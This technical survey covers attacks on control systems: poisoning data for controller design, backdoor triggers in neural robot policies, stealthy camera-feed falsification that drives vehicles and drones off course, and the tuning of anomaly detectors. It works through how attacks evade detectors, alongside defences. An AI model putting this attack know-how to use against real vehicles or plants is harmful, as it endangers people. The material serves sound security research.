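Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, looked for edits that escape a better check. Their detector computes the sum of squared residuals, scaled by the size of the noise, for every plant that the designer thinks possible, and uses the smallest sum as its score. They let the attacker scale, mix and shift the state readings as they arrive, and worked out which of these edits leave the score unchanged for any data. Such edits apply a single fixed rotation or reflection to the states, suitably scaled, and keep the apparent plant among those the designer thinks possible.

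With one state, the only such edit is to reverse the sign of every recorded offset. The log then fits x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) − u(k). The factor is still a plausible 1.1, the residuals are as small as before, and no recorded offset grows unexpectedly. The designer concludes that steering acts in the opposite direction and chooses a gain of +0.6. The attack stops before the controller goes into service, so the live readings have the right sign and the factor of the real closed loop is 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7.

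In a simulated vehicle suspension with four states, the clean design gave a loop whose largest eigenvalue had magnitude 0.924. The attack raised this to 2.674 and left the score at practically zero. An earlier method that changed the data by a similar amount reached only 1.234 and produced a very large score. However, the attacker in this study knows the true plant, the design method and the detector. The edits are also large. When Tsuboi and colleagues penalised departures from the original data, which cut the total change by about three fifths, the loop stayed stable. The result also assumes that the designer knows nothing about B, the effect of the inputs, whereas a designer who knows that steering right moves the vehicle right can rule out the reversed log.

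### What the records alone cannot settle

A designer with physical knowledge can catch these particular edits. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) asked what a designer without such knowledge can guarantee. In their setting, the input records and some sensors' records are protected from tampering and are called trusted channels. An attacker who knows everything can change the other sensors' records arbitrarily. The designer knows which records are protected but doesn't know the plant or the measurement map, which turns the plant's state into sensor readings.

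Shinohara and colleagues proved three limits, the first of which is that nobody can, from a dataset alone, certify that it is free of poisoning or identify which channels an attacker has altered. Suppose the lane vehicle also has a strain gauge on its steering, and the offset records are protected but the strain records are not. The log shows 1 unit of strain for every metre of offset. That may be the true ratio, or the true ratio may be 2 units per metre and an attacker halved the strain records. The log is identical in both cases, so a detector that passes the untouched log must also pass the poisoned one.

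It follows that the unprotected records cannot narrow down the plant. Any plant that fits the protected records also fits the full set, because the attacker could have written whatever makes up the difference. A designer who wants the best worst-case guarantee can therefore do no better than to ignore the unprotected records. (Someone who thinks an attack unlikely may still get a better controller on average by using them.)

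The last limitation concerns safety constraints. If the strain must stay below 1 unit, the untouched log would allow an offset of 1 metre, but the halved log would allow only half a metre. No controller designed from these records can be guaranteed to respect the limit. In practice, the records of every output with a hard safety limit should be kept in protected storage.

Extra sensors solve this problem if the designer knows the measurement map. Suppose three sensors are known to report the offset in metres, and two records agree while the third shows twice their value. If the attacker can reach only one store, the third record is false. Control theorists generalise this to sparse observability, the property that the plant's state can still be determined after any set of sensors of a given size is removed. If the designer does not know the map, the third sensor may measure a quantity that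 is twice the offset, so the disagreement is not evidence of tampering. Each further sensor adds another unknown measurement rule, and even knowing the maximum number of altered channels does not help.

Detection becomes possible with a further assumption about the attack. The method in *Secure Data Reconstruction* (2025) recovers falsified runs of a linear plant if the designer has one run that is free of attacks. *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead assumes a limit on how often attacks occur, and shows that an estimator based on absolute rather than squared errors then comes close to the true plant. The first assumption is easier to defend because a designer can record a clean run but has no control over how often an attacker strikes.

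### Rebuilding the records from live measurements

Shinohara and colleagues get their clean data from the plant while the controller is running. They start from data-enabled predictive control (DeePC). At each step, this controller searches for weighted sums of recorded input and output windows whose first part matches the latest inputs and outputs, and treats the rest of each sum as a possible future. It picks the best future that respects the limits and applies its first inputs. Its commands equal those of a predictive controller that knows the true model if the records are clean, noise-free and persistently exciting, but poisoned records make it predict false futures.

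Their defence, Secure DeePC, uses only the protected records in its first phase. During this phase it enforces the limits on the inputs and the protected outputs, and adds a tiny random variation to every command so that the live inputs become persistently exciting.

Once the controller has enough live readings from all the sensors, including those whose old records may be false, it learns a fixed formula that gives each unprotected output from the recent inputs and protected outputs. It then applies the formula to the old protected records to calculate what the unprotected ones should have contained. In the strain example, the live readings would show 2 units per metre, and the controller would double the stored values. The difference between the stored and calculated values is the attack. This does not contradict the first limit, because the live readings are evidence from outside the dataset.

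In the second phase the controller runs ordinary DeePC on the rebuilt records and enforces every limit.

The team simulated a cart balancing a pendulum. The records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, but the attacker corrupted the record of the cart's speed by subtracting the position from it. Ordinary DeePC diverged in all 20 trials. A version that permanently ignored the speed record followed its targets but exceeded the speed limit at around 5 and 15 seconds. Secure DeePC slightly exceeded the limit at the start but stayed within it after the switch.

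That early violation results from the design, since the first phase has no speed limit to enforce. For a plant with one input and the ten-step memory of this simulation, the paper's bound implies that the first phase ends within about 39 steps, or four seconds. A limit that the plant must not break even for four seconds needs another safeguard. The proof also requires that the protected outputs determine the whole state and that there be no noise. Noise makes the formula inexact, and the team leaves that case to future work. Most importantly, the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the live measurements. Yu and colleagues have already simulated attacks on the live readings of this type of controller, and false readings during the first phase would cause Secure DeePC to learn a false formula.

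### Controllers that behave until a signal appears

A gain of −2.9 is obvious within a second of driving. A more patient attacker would prefer a backdoor, which leaves the controller driving well until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues (*BADControl*, USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026) plant a backdoor in a low-level controller by poisoning operational data. They choose the edits that make the finished loop respond as strongly as possible at one frequency, which a particular driving manoeuvre or a set of patches on the road can supply.

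The lane vehicle shows why ordinary tests might miss this. Suppose poisoned data lead the designer to choose the excessive steering gain from the earlier example, −2.05, which gives a loop factor of −0.95. A steady side wind that pushes the vehicle 5 cm every step leaves it less than 3 cm off centre, compared with 10 cm under the proper gain, so the poisoned controller would do better in a crosswind test. If the same 5 cm push alternates between left and right, the swings build up to a metre off centre. In a loop this simple, camera noise would cause swings that reveal the excessive gain. A controller with more adjustable parameters can confine its strong response to a narrow band of frequencies, which could make the fault harder to detect.

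Neural-network policies give an attacker far more opportunities. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor triggered by printed patches into a policy for a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The attack has to work even though the robot also relies on sensor readings outside the attacker's control. On the physical robot, it worked more consistently than earlier attacks, and the robot still did its normal task well. This is the best evidence that such triggers work outside simulation, though it comes from one small platform. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) points out that neural-network controllers have been studied much less than image classifiers. In a controller, a trigger directly alters the physical command.

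Inspecting the training data is not enough to prevent these attacks, because attackers can also target other components. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), the attacker uses the simulator in which the policy trains. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) alters the stored weights of a cleanly trained policy. *When the World Lies* (2026) poisons a pretrained world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. The victim downloads the model and plans with it, or trains a policy on it, using clean data. Whenever the trigger is present, the victim's own optimisation leads to the attacker's preferred action. On most tasks, though not for every robot body, performance without the trigger stayed close enough to normal to pass standard checks.

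Random testing will not find the trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) gives two typical examples, a patch of three by three pixels in the corner of the picture and a particular sequence of actions over four steps. Nine greyscale pixels with 256 levels each can form about 5 × 10²¹ patterns. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes other attacks in which the trigger is another agent's behaviour, so the designer cannot confine the search to altered pictures. Both papers therefore propose defences that monitor the policy while it runs.

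### Checks before release

The first defence is protected storage. The results above imply that it should hold the input records, every output with a safety limit, and enough other outputs to determine the plant's state. Trained network weights, pretrained models and the training simulator need the same protection. But if somebody misled the lane vehicle's camera during the test drives, the offsets were already false when they were stored, and protected storage will not correct them.

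The designer therefore also needs a short trusted experiment. An engineer drives one vehicle on a closed track, varies the steering, and measures the position with a separate instrument that nobody else can access. Without noise, a plant with n states and m inputs needs at least (m + 1)(n + 1) − 1 steps for persistent excitation of order n + 1, which is three for the lane vehicle and 14 for the batch reactor. Many more steps are needed with noise, but ten minutes of driving gives 6,000.

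The engineer should then fit one model to the trusted data and another to the archive, even if the controller needs neither. Digge and colleagues observe that modelling used to provide a natural point at which to spot inconsistent data, and that direct methods remove it. The difference between a factor of 3.1 and one of 1.1 is obvious without a statistical test. The reversed log is as easy to detect. If the engineer steers 0.5 m to the right for one step, the true and reversed models predict positions 1 m apart, which is nearly seven standard deviations of the vehicle's normal residual.

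Finally, the designer should try the computed gain on the real plant, because this tests A + BK itself, whatever happened to the data. With the gain of −2.9, a vehicle that starts 5 cm off centre will be 9 cm off on the other side after one step, then 16, 29 and 52 cm off on alternating sides. It leaves the lane on the sixth step, too soon for a human to intervene, so the test needs an automatic switch back to the old gain. A switch set at 30 cm, for example, would act at 52 cm, and the old gain would then halve the offset at each step. The designer should also shake the steering at one frequency after another and measure the response, which should expose the kind of peak that Burbano and colleagues plant. No comparable sweep exists for a trigger in a picture. A designer who cannot vouch for a policy's training and storage has to limit what its commands can do while the policy is running.

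## Attacks on sensing and decisions while the system runs

An attacker who can alter a system's live inputs does not need to tamper with its training data. How often a network misreads images is a poor guide to the danger of attacks on live inputs, though researchers usually score them this way. The lane vehicle recovers from a single large misreading within a few steps, but an error that starts at one centimetre and keeps growing can take it out of the lane while barely changing how often the alarm sounds.

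An attack succeeds if the plant leaves its safe set before an alarm, a fallback controller or a person can respond, so even an obvious attack can work. The sudden 0.8 m bias almost always sets off the alarm at once, but a response that takes one second still comes too late.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) counts an attack as successful only if the model's wrong prediction causes the whole system to fail. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, found that 74.6 per cent of the studies it covered tested only the component under attack rather than the whole system. It cites evidence that an attack can fool a camera's object detector up to 98 per cent of the time without affecting the software that tracks the object from frame to frame.

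### An error that grows at the plant's own rate

Suppose an attacker subtracts s(k) from every offset that the lane vehicle's camera network reports. The false part starts at s(0) = 0.01 m and grows by the same factor as the offset of an unsteered vehicle:

s(k+1) = 1.1s(k)

The controller now works from an apparent offset e(k) = x(k) − s(k), plus the usual camera error. Subtracting the equation for s from the vehicle's own equation gives

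e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) − 0.6v(k) + w(k)

This is exactly how the real offset behaves when there is no attack. The steering keeps e near zero, but nothing corrects s. The true offset is e + s, so it averages 3 cm after one second, 7 cm after two, 17 cm after three and 45 cm after four. It passes 1 m at step 49, about five seconds after the attack began, while the reported offset still averages zero.

The attack barely changes the residual. On the first step, it lowers the residual by 1 cm, a fifteenth of its standard deviation, which raises the chance of an alarm from 0.270 to 0.276 per cent. From the second step on, the false parts of the measurement and the prediction cancel, so every residual is the same as it would have been without the attack.

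A person in the vehicle would do only slightly better. For the first two seconds, the drift stays within the normal 7 cm jitter. Someone who notices it at 45 cm has less than a second left to react.

### Stealth against every possible detector

A better detector might catch an attack that a threshold on the residual misses, so *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) defines stealth without reference to any particular detector. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector, at any time, has a detection rate more than ε above its false-alarm rate. Random guessing makes the two rates equal, so ε limits how much any detector can improve on guessing. If no detector can do better than guessing, the attack is strictly stealthy.

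They calculate this margin from two standard measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. One of these, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Any detector raises the alarm for a particular set of measurement records, so the largest margin it can achieve is the total variation between the distributions of records with and without the attack.

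Total variation is hard to calculate for a long record, so the proofs use the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL). This is the average, over records made under attack, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the record is with the attack than without it. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and the contributions of successive time steps add up. The two measures are linked by

total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

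so an attack is ε-stealthy if its divergence never exceeds log(1/(1 − ε²)). An earlier definition let the divergence grow steadily with time, which meant that a patient detector would eventually catch an attack that counted as stealthy.

The lane example can be worked out exactly. The best detector predicts each measurement from all the earlier ones and checks for a shift in its prediction errors. If the first false offset is 1 cm, the divergence is 0.0106. The inequality then limits the margin to at most 10 percentage points, and the exact total variation is 5.8 points.

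| First false offset | Time until the true offset passes 1 m | Largest margin for any detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm | 7.3 seconds | 0.6 percentage points |
| 1 cm | 4.9 seconds | 5.8 percentage points |
| 10 cm | 2.5 seconds | 53 percentage points |

These margins hold even for a detector whose designer knows when the attack will start and how large it will be, so tuning the threshold cannot improve on them. The attacker can make the attack almost as stealthy as they want by waiting a little longer. Cutting the first offset to a tenth of its size adds only 2.4 seconds to the wait.

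### Which plants are open to this attack

Real plants and neural controllers are rarely linear. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic therefore write the plant as

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + Bu(k) + w(k)

where f describes how the plant moves by itself and B the effect of the command. A camera turns the state x into a picture G(x). The controller, which may be a single network that maps pixels to steering, computes u from the picture and the readings of any other sensors.

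The attacker replaces G(x) with G(x − s), the picture that the camera would have taken if the plant had been at x − s, and shifts the other readings to match. The false part then follows

s(k+1) = f(x̂(k)) − f(x̂(k) − s(k))

where x̂ is the attacker's estimate of the true state. For a linear plant the estimate cancels out, leaving the rule from the lane example.

Such a picture is an ordinary view of the road from a slightly different place, with no strange pattern in it, and the network processes it correctly. The usual defence in machine learning, training a network to resist small disturbances in its input, gives no protection against such pictures.

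The paper proves that a stealthy and harmful attack exists under three main conditions. Without an attack, the closed loop must return to its operating point exponentially fast after a small disturbance. The plant must be able to drift arbitrarily far without control after a small starting error, even when bounded disturbances act on it. The plant and controller must also be close enough to linear, and the faster the loop converges, the more curvature they can have. Another theorem drops the limit on curvature, but the attack may then be easier to detect.

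Faster convergence makes an attack harder to detect because any difference between the falsified run and a normal one dies out sooner and leaves less evidence. Faster divergence of the uncontrolled plant makes the attack more harmful because the state leaves the safe set sooner and the attacker has to stay hidden for less time. If the lane vehicle's factor were 1.2 instead of 1.1, an attack starting at 1 cm would take 2.6 seconds, while at 1.05 it would take 9.5 seconds.

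Tuning a nonlinear loop to settle quickly may therefore help a stealthy attacker. For a linear plant with a linear controller, tuning makes no difference to the attacker. For example, the lane vehicle's residual does not depend on its steering gain.

A plant that is stable without control is better protected. With a factor of 0.9, the false part would shrink by itself. To keep the vehicle 1 m off centre, the attacker would have to add 10 cm at every step, which would appear in every residual. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic expect such stability to give some security but leave proving it to later work. Their conditions are only sufficient, so a system that does not meet them may still be open to attack.

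Poor perception can also hinder the attacker. The proofs assume that the network's error stays below some bound near the operating point, and if that bound is large, they may not guarantee stealth. Poor perception is not a useful defence, however, because the same errors make the vehicle harder to control in normal operation.

### What the attacker has to know and reach

The attacker needs to know how the plant moves without control and how the conventional sensors respond to its state. They do not need the weights of the perception network or the statistics of the noise. For a nonlinear plant, a stealthier attack also requires a good running estimate of the true state. Without one, the attacker can let s follow f, but the harm they can do without detection may be limited.

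An attacker with only a rough model can evade a simple detector. Suppose the lane vehicle's attacker believes that the factor is 1.2 when it is really 1.1. The false offset grows too quickly, and every residual shifts by a tenth of the previous offset. The vehicle leaves its lane at step 27. By then the residual has shifted by 11 cm, but the chance of an alarm on that step is only about 1.3 per cent. A detector that added up small shifts over time would be more likely to catch the attack.

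Access is the harder requirement to meet. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic doubt that anyone could produce the right sequence of pictures by tampering with the scene, because the picture has to change with the vehicle's motion at every step. They assume the attacker has got into the camera's software or the link between camera and controller, and they note that people have already installed custom firmware on Hyundai and Tesla cars. In the designer's inventory, this attacker needs write access to the live pictures, which someone who can only alter the scene does not have.

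### Simulated pendulums, cars and drones

The team tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps it balanced. A network trained on 500 pictures estimated the angle, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning acted directly on the pixels and the measured speed. Starting from a false state of 0.001, the attack drove the rod into the unsafe region. When the attacker's estimate of the state was accurate to about 0.05, the residuals looked the same as in normal operation. Larger estimation errors made the residuals stand out more.

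In the team's second simulation, a car travelled at 25 metres a second under a controller that used camera images and a heading sensor. The attacker shifted each image sideways and falsified the heading to match. The detectors had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the average alarm rate over 1,000 runs did not change when the attack began. One of the detectors accumulates evidence over time, so the attack can evade more than simple threshold tests.

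This car drifts much more slowly than the lane vehicle. In the paper's linear model, a false heading of 0.001 radians moves the car 2.5 cm sideways each second, so it would take about 40 seconds to drift a metre. The five-second figure in the lane example comes from an unusually unstable plant. Forty seconds would be long enough for an independent position check every few seconds to work.

In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) applied the same idea to a simulated quadcopter. The drone had to follow a ground vehicle carrying a square marker and, in a separate task, land on it. The attacker falsified the camera images, satellite-positioning readings and motion readings. The drone strayed up to 3 m from its course in the first task and 1 m in the second, at which point the marker left the camera's view. Two detectors, one using a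 physical model and the other a neural network trained on normal flights, continued to raise alarms at their normal rate of about 1 per cent of steps.

The size of the first false step mattered, as in the lane example. At 0.001 and 0.01, neither detector's alarm rate rose above 1.4 per cent. At 0.1, the model-based detector caught 26 per cent of attacks on the following task and 55 per cent on the landing task, while the neural network caught 55 and 79 per cent respectively.

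When the attacker falsified only the pictures, the other sensors continued to report the drone's true motion, so the two sets of readings disagreed. The model-based detector's alarm rate reached 79 per cent at a deviation of 0.4 m and 100 per cent at 0.6 m in one task, and 65 per cent at 0.4 m in the other. To avoid detection, an attacker therefore has to control every sensor that gives information about the same quantity. The lane vehicle has only one such sensor, so adding a second position sensor that the attacker cannot reach would limit how far the vehicle could drift unnoticed.

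### Illusory attacks on trained policies

The definition of stealth also applies to trained policies, even those with no model for computing a residual. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) look for the false observations that most reduce the policy's reward while keeping the divergence between normal and attacked records of observations and actions below ε. They call an attack with zero divergence perfect.

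They explain the idea with a one-move game. It starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and the policy must choose the action that suits the state. Without an attack, its average reward is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts this to 0, but the policy then receives report A two thirds of the time, and anyone counting the reports will notice. A perfect illusory attacker lies every time the state is A and half the time when it is B. The average reward falls to 1/6, but report A still arrives a third of the time, so counting the reports does not reveal the attack.

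In longer tasks, the perfect attack replaces the policy's observations with those from a simulation. It starts the simulation from the mirror image of the true starting state, which is just as likely as the original, and calculates how the mirrored system would respond to each of the policy's actions. In a pole-balancing task, the policy responds to the simulated pole, so the real pole falls.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested attacks on four standard simulated tasks, with a detector set to raise false alarms in 3 per cent of episodes. The table gives the average reward, where higher is better for the policy, and the percentage of episodes the detector flagged. The conventional attack is not designed to avoid detection, while the learned illusory attack uses reinforcement learning to balance harm against stealth.

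| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Holding a pendulum upright | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| Running on two legs | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopping on one leg | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

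In most cases, making an attack stealthy did little to reduce the harm it caused. The exception was the perfect attack on the hopping robot, which removed less than a third of the robot's reward. The learned attack did far more harm there, but the evidence that it is stealthy comes from tests with one detector.

The team also showed short videos of the pole and pendulum tasks to ten people who knew nothing about the attacks. The viewers judged 34 per cent of the normal videos suspicious, 32 per cent of those with an illusory attack, and more than 80 per cent of those with a conventional attack. Ten people are too few to show that humans can't detect illusory attacks, but the result is still a reason not to rely on an operator who sees the same falsified data as the controller.

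These attacks assume that the policy cannot observe its reward while it is running. A robot with a fall sensor on a line the attacker cannot reach would quickly detect that the pole in its observations was not the real one.

### Whole vehicles, and what they remember

The attackers described so far could all rewrite the sensor data. Most published attacks on vehicles use much weaker methods, such as a printed patch on a stop sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed patched signs on a real road, measured how often four object detectors missed them at each distance, and fed those miss rates into a complete simulated driving system. The most effective attack made its target detector miss the sign 71 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour.

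The earlier patches failed because their designers had not accounted for the rest of the car, and the detector missed the sign only at distances that did not affect whether the car stopped. At 30 miles an hour, the car needed about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m from the sign, one detector still recognised the patched sign in 90 per cent of pictures. The tracking software had registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance, so later misses made no difference. When the team redesigned the patches around the car's braking distance and the size of the sign at each range, the rate of violations rose by around 70 percentage points.

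Commercial cars were harder still to fool, although *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had shown that doctored signs could consistently mislead one production car. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent models from leading brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a network, built each on two publicly available networks, and tried them on stop signs and speed-limit signs. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked, and the overall success rate was 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred between academic networks.

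The other two combinations, both aimed at the same car's recognition of stop signs, worked every time, so the low average gives that car's maker little reassurance. The team ran each combination only three times, at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park in bright sun. The attackers had no access to the cars' networks, so the low overall rate is evidence that attacks transfer poorly from one network to another. The rate may be higher for an attacker who buys the car and experiments on it.

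One likely reason for the resistance is that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it. The experimenters showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute, then drove past the place where it had been, and these three cars still acted as if it were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If there are 20 such moments, and a patch succeeds at each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 12 per cent of the time.

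Memory makes the opposite attack easier, because a fake sign needs to fool the network only once. If it has a 10 per cent chance at each of the 20 moments, it gets into the car's memory 88 per cent of the time. Memory also does not fully explain the resistance. The one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that fell for two of them had a memory for signs.

Some trained agents have another kind of memory, an internal state that they update with each picture. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked one such agent. They had full access to its network but limited how much they could change each pixel. On a walking task, an attack that treated each picture separately cut the agent's reward by only 1.84 per cent, while one whose disturbances changed smoothly from picture to picture cut it by 26 per cent. On the video game Pong, however, the first kind of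 attack removed two thirds of the score, so an internal memory is not reliable protection.

### Safety controllers that forget

Automatic emergency braking is the last safeguard in many cars, and its rules are simple enough to show what happens when a controller has no memory. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tests braking and cruise controllers in simulated cars that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Earlier research had shown that objects placed near a road can make lidar software miss obstacles or report false ones. The team inserted errors of this type into the software's output and observed how the controllers reacted.

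When the car in front vanished from the data for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway, the simulated car hit it in 27.3 per cent of runs. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds. False obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of motorway runs, and almost three quarters of those obstacles had appeared for less than 0.3 seconds. If detections flickered on and off, the car alternately braked and accelerated in about half the runs, even when each error was small.

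Errors that last a fraction of a second can therefore be enough for an attack to succeed if they come at the right moment. Simple changes to the controller helped. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three successive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the motorway collisions to 9.4 per cent of runs, but journeys took 6.8 per cent longer.

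These rates are evidence about how the controllers respond once an attacker has caused the error. The team did not attack a lidar or measure how often anyone could. Estimating the risk to a particular car also requires evidence about how hard it is to cause an error, which the traffic-sign tests provide.

### A physical trigger in industrial monitoring

There is less evidence from industrial equipment. *SHM*, a paper from the French research institute CEA-List, reports an experiment on structural health monitoring, which uses vibration sensors to find defects in structures such as rails and bridges. The researchers trained a network to estimate the position and size of defects in a metal plate, and planted a backdoor during training. The trigger was an object placed on the plate. The network worked normally without the object, but failed to report a real defect in more than 80 per cent of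 trials with it in place. In purely digital tests, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. A physical object is a less reliable trigger because it interacts with the defect and alters the signals that both produce.

This experiment had no control loop, so it could not show whether a structure would have failed. The timescale would also be very different, because a crack in a rail may take months to become dangerous. The object has to be there at every measurement in that time, or the network will report the defect. But the attacker needs no access to the monitoring computer once training is over, and an inspector who finds the object may see only a piece of metal on a rail.

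## Choosing a detector and working out what it will miss

The usual defence against attacks on live signals is a detector that raises an alarm. To choose one, a designer must decide what quantity to test, how to accumulate evidence over time, where to set the threshold, and how to state the detector's performance. Khazraei and colleagues proved that some attacks on unstable plants stay hidden from any detector, but a designer can calculate how much damage an attacker could do without setting off a particular detector's alarm.

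### The quantity to test

So far, the lane vehicle's alarm has compared each reading with what the previous reading predicted. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator in control engineering, makes its prediction from all the earlier readings. It updates its estimate x̂ of the plant's state by

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + Lr(k), where r(k) = y(k) − Cx̂(k)

A and B describe the plant, C converts the state into a sensor reading, and the gain L determines how far each residual r moves the estimate. The designer computes L from the noise levels to minimise the average squared error. For the lane vehicle, this lowers the residual's standard deviation from 0.15 m to 0.117 m. It also makes successive residuals independent, so false-alarm rates are easier to calculate.

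The filter helps most against a constant false offset. Suppose the vehicle were stable, with a factor of 0.9 instead of 1.1 and a steering gain of 0.4, so that feedback still halves the offset each step. A constant false offset of 1 m then shifts the old residual by 10 cm but the Kalman residual by 48 cm, because the filter corrects its estimate by only about an eighth of each disagreement.

Both residuals require a model of the plant. In *Data-Driven Detection of Stealthy IA Attacks in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen, Liu and Jiang (2026) compute test quantities directly from operating data for plants whose exact model and noise statistics are unknown. However, the data must be clean, and this cannot be verified from the data alone.

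### Accumulating evidence

With several sensors, r is a list of residuals, and the usual way to combine them is

z(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k)

where Σ is the residuals' covariance matrix in normal operation. If the noise is normally distributed, z follows a chi-squared distribution whose average equals the number of sensors, m. The chi-squared test raises an alarm whenever z exceeds a threshold α. With one sensor, z is the squared residual in units of its variance, so α = 9 is the three-standard-deviation rule from the lane example.

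This test forgets each residual as soon as it has checked it. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b)

It raises an alarm when the total S exceeds a threshold τ, then resets S to zero. The bias b has to be larger than m, or S would climb to τ even without an attack. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives a procedure for choosing b first and then the τ that produces a desired false-alarm rate.

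An attacker who controls the readings can hold z just below α indefinitely without triggering the chi-squared test. Under CUSUM, they can keep z above b only briefly before the total reaches τ.

### Setting the threshold

If the noise is normally distributed, the designer can look up the chi-squared threshold for any false-alarm rate. Real noise often has heavier tails, and the alarm then sounds more often than planned. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses generalised Chebyshev inequalities to choose a threshold that guarantees the rate for every noise distribution with given moments, such as its mean and variance. The ordinary Chebyshev inequality shows how large such a threshold can be. A quantity lies more than n standard deviations from its mean at most 1/n² of the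 time, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent takes a threshold of 19 standard deviations. For the lane vehicle's Kalman residual that is 2.2 m, more than the full width of the safe set.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold by rank, without a formula for the noise. The designer collects n scores from clean operation and, for a false-alarm rate of at most a, uses the score whose rank from the smallest is (1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up. With 999 clean scores and a target of 1 per cent, this is the 990th smallest. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the scores are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the clean and new scores together would not change their joint distribution. Attacks and seasonal changes break this condition.

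*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) compared threshold rules on two years of attack-free data from Melbourne's pedestrian counters, with a target of 1 per cent false alarms. A fixed threshold of three standard deviations gave 4.7 per cent, ordinary conformal prediction gave 2.4 per cent, and an adaptive version that continually adjusted its threshold using the observed alarm rate gave 1.1 per cent. But the adaptive rule brings the alarm rate back to its target whatever caused the change, so it may come to treat a long attack as normal.

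None of these rules accounts for the damage a missed attack would cause. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) chooses the threshold by weighing the losses from false alarms against the damage expected between the start of an attack and its detection. That damage depends on when the attack happens. An attack on the lane vehicle would do more damage beside oncoming traffic than on an empty road.

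### The worst damage an undetected attack can do

Researchers usually state a detector's performance as error rates and delays on a set of attacks. For example, *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017) reports that a detector took 18.8 seconds on average to detect a replay attack and missed 64 per cent of the attacked samples. When the attacker had estimated the plant's model, the detector took 6.1 seconds but missed 89 per cent of the samples. The two measures rank the attacks in opposite orders, and neither measures the physical damage.

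A high detection rate can be misleading, because anyone can create attacks that are easy to detect, and an attacker who knows the detector will not use them. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016) shows this problem on a room-sized water-treatment testbed, where a pump adds acid and a pH below 5 damages the filters. Urbina and colleagues first falsified the pH reading, and both a single-reading test and a cumulative test raised the alarm. They then made the pump ignore commands to switch off while reporting that it had obeyed, which only the cumulative test caught. That test also easily detected several random attacks, so its detection rate in these trials would have been 100 per cent.

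One way to compare detectors is to assume an attacker who knows the detector and always evades it. For each threshold, the assessor works out the average time between false alarms and the largest deviation that any attack can cause without an alarm. The poster *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* plots this deviation against the time between false alarms. The detector with the lower curve is better because, at the same false-alarm rate, an undetected attacker can do less damage.

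The stable version of the lane vehicle shows how much the choice of detector matters. In the table, all three tests have the same false-alarm rate, and the CUSUM test uses b = 2.

| Test | Largest residual the attacker can hold | Offset this produces |
|---|---|---|
| Old residual, three standard deviations | 0.41 m | 3.3 m |
| Kalman residual, three standard deviations | 0.32 m | 0.54 m |
| Kalman residual, CUSUM | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |

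An undetected attacker can push the vehicle far out of its lane with the old residual, but cannot hold it outside the 1 m limit with either of the others. (Under CUSUM, a short burst can briefly exceed the figure in the table.) A detection rate on recorded attacks could not establish this, because the next attacker may do something not in the recordings.

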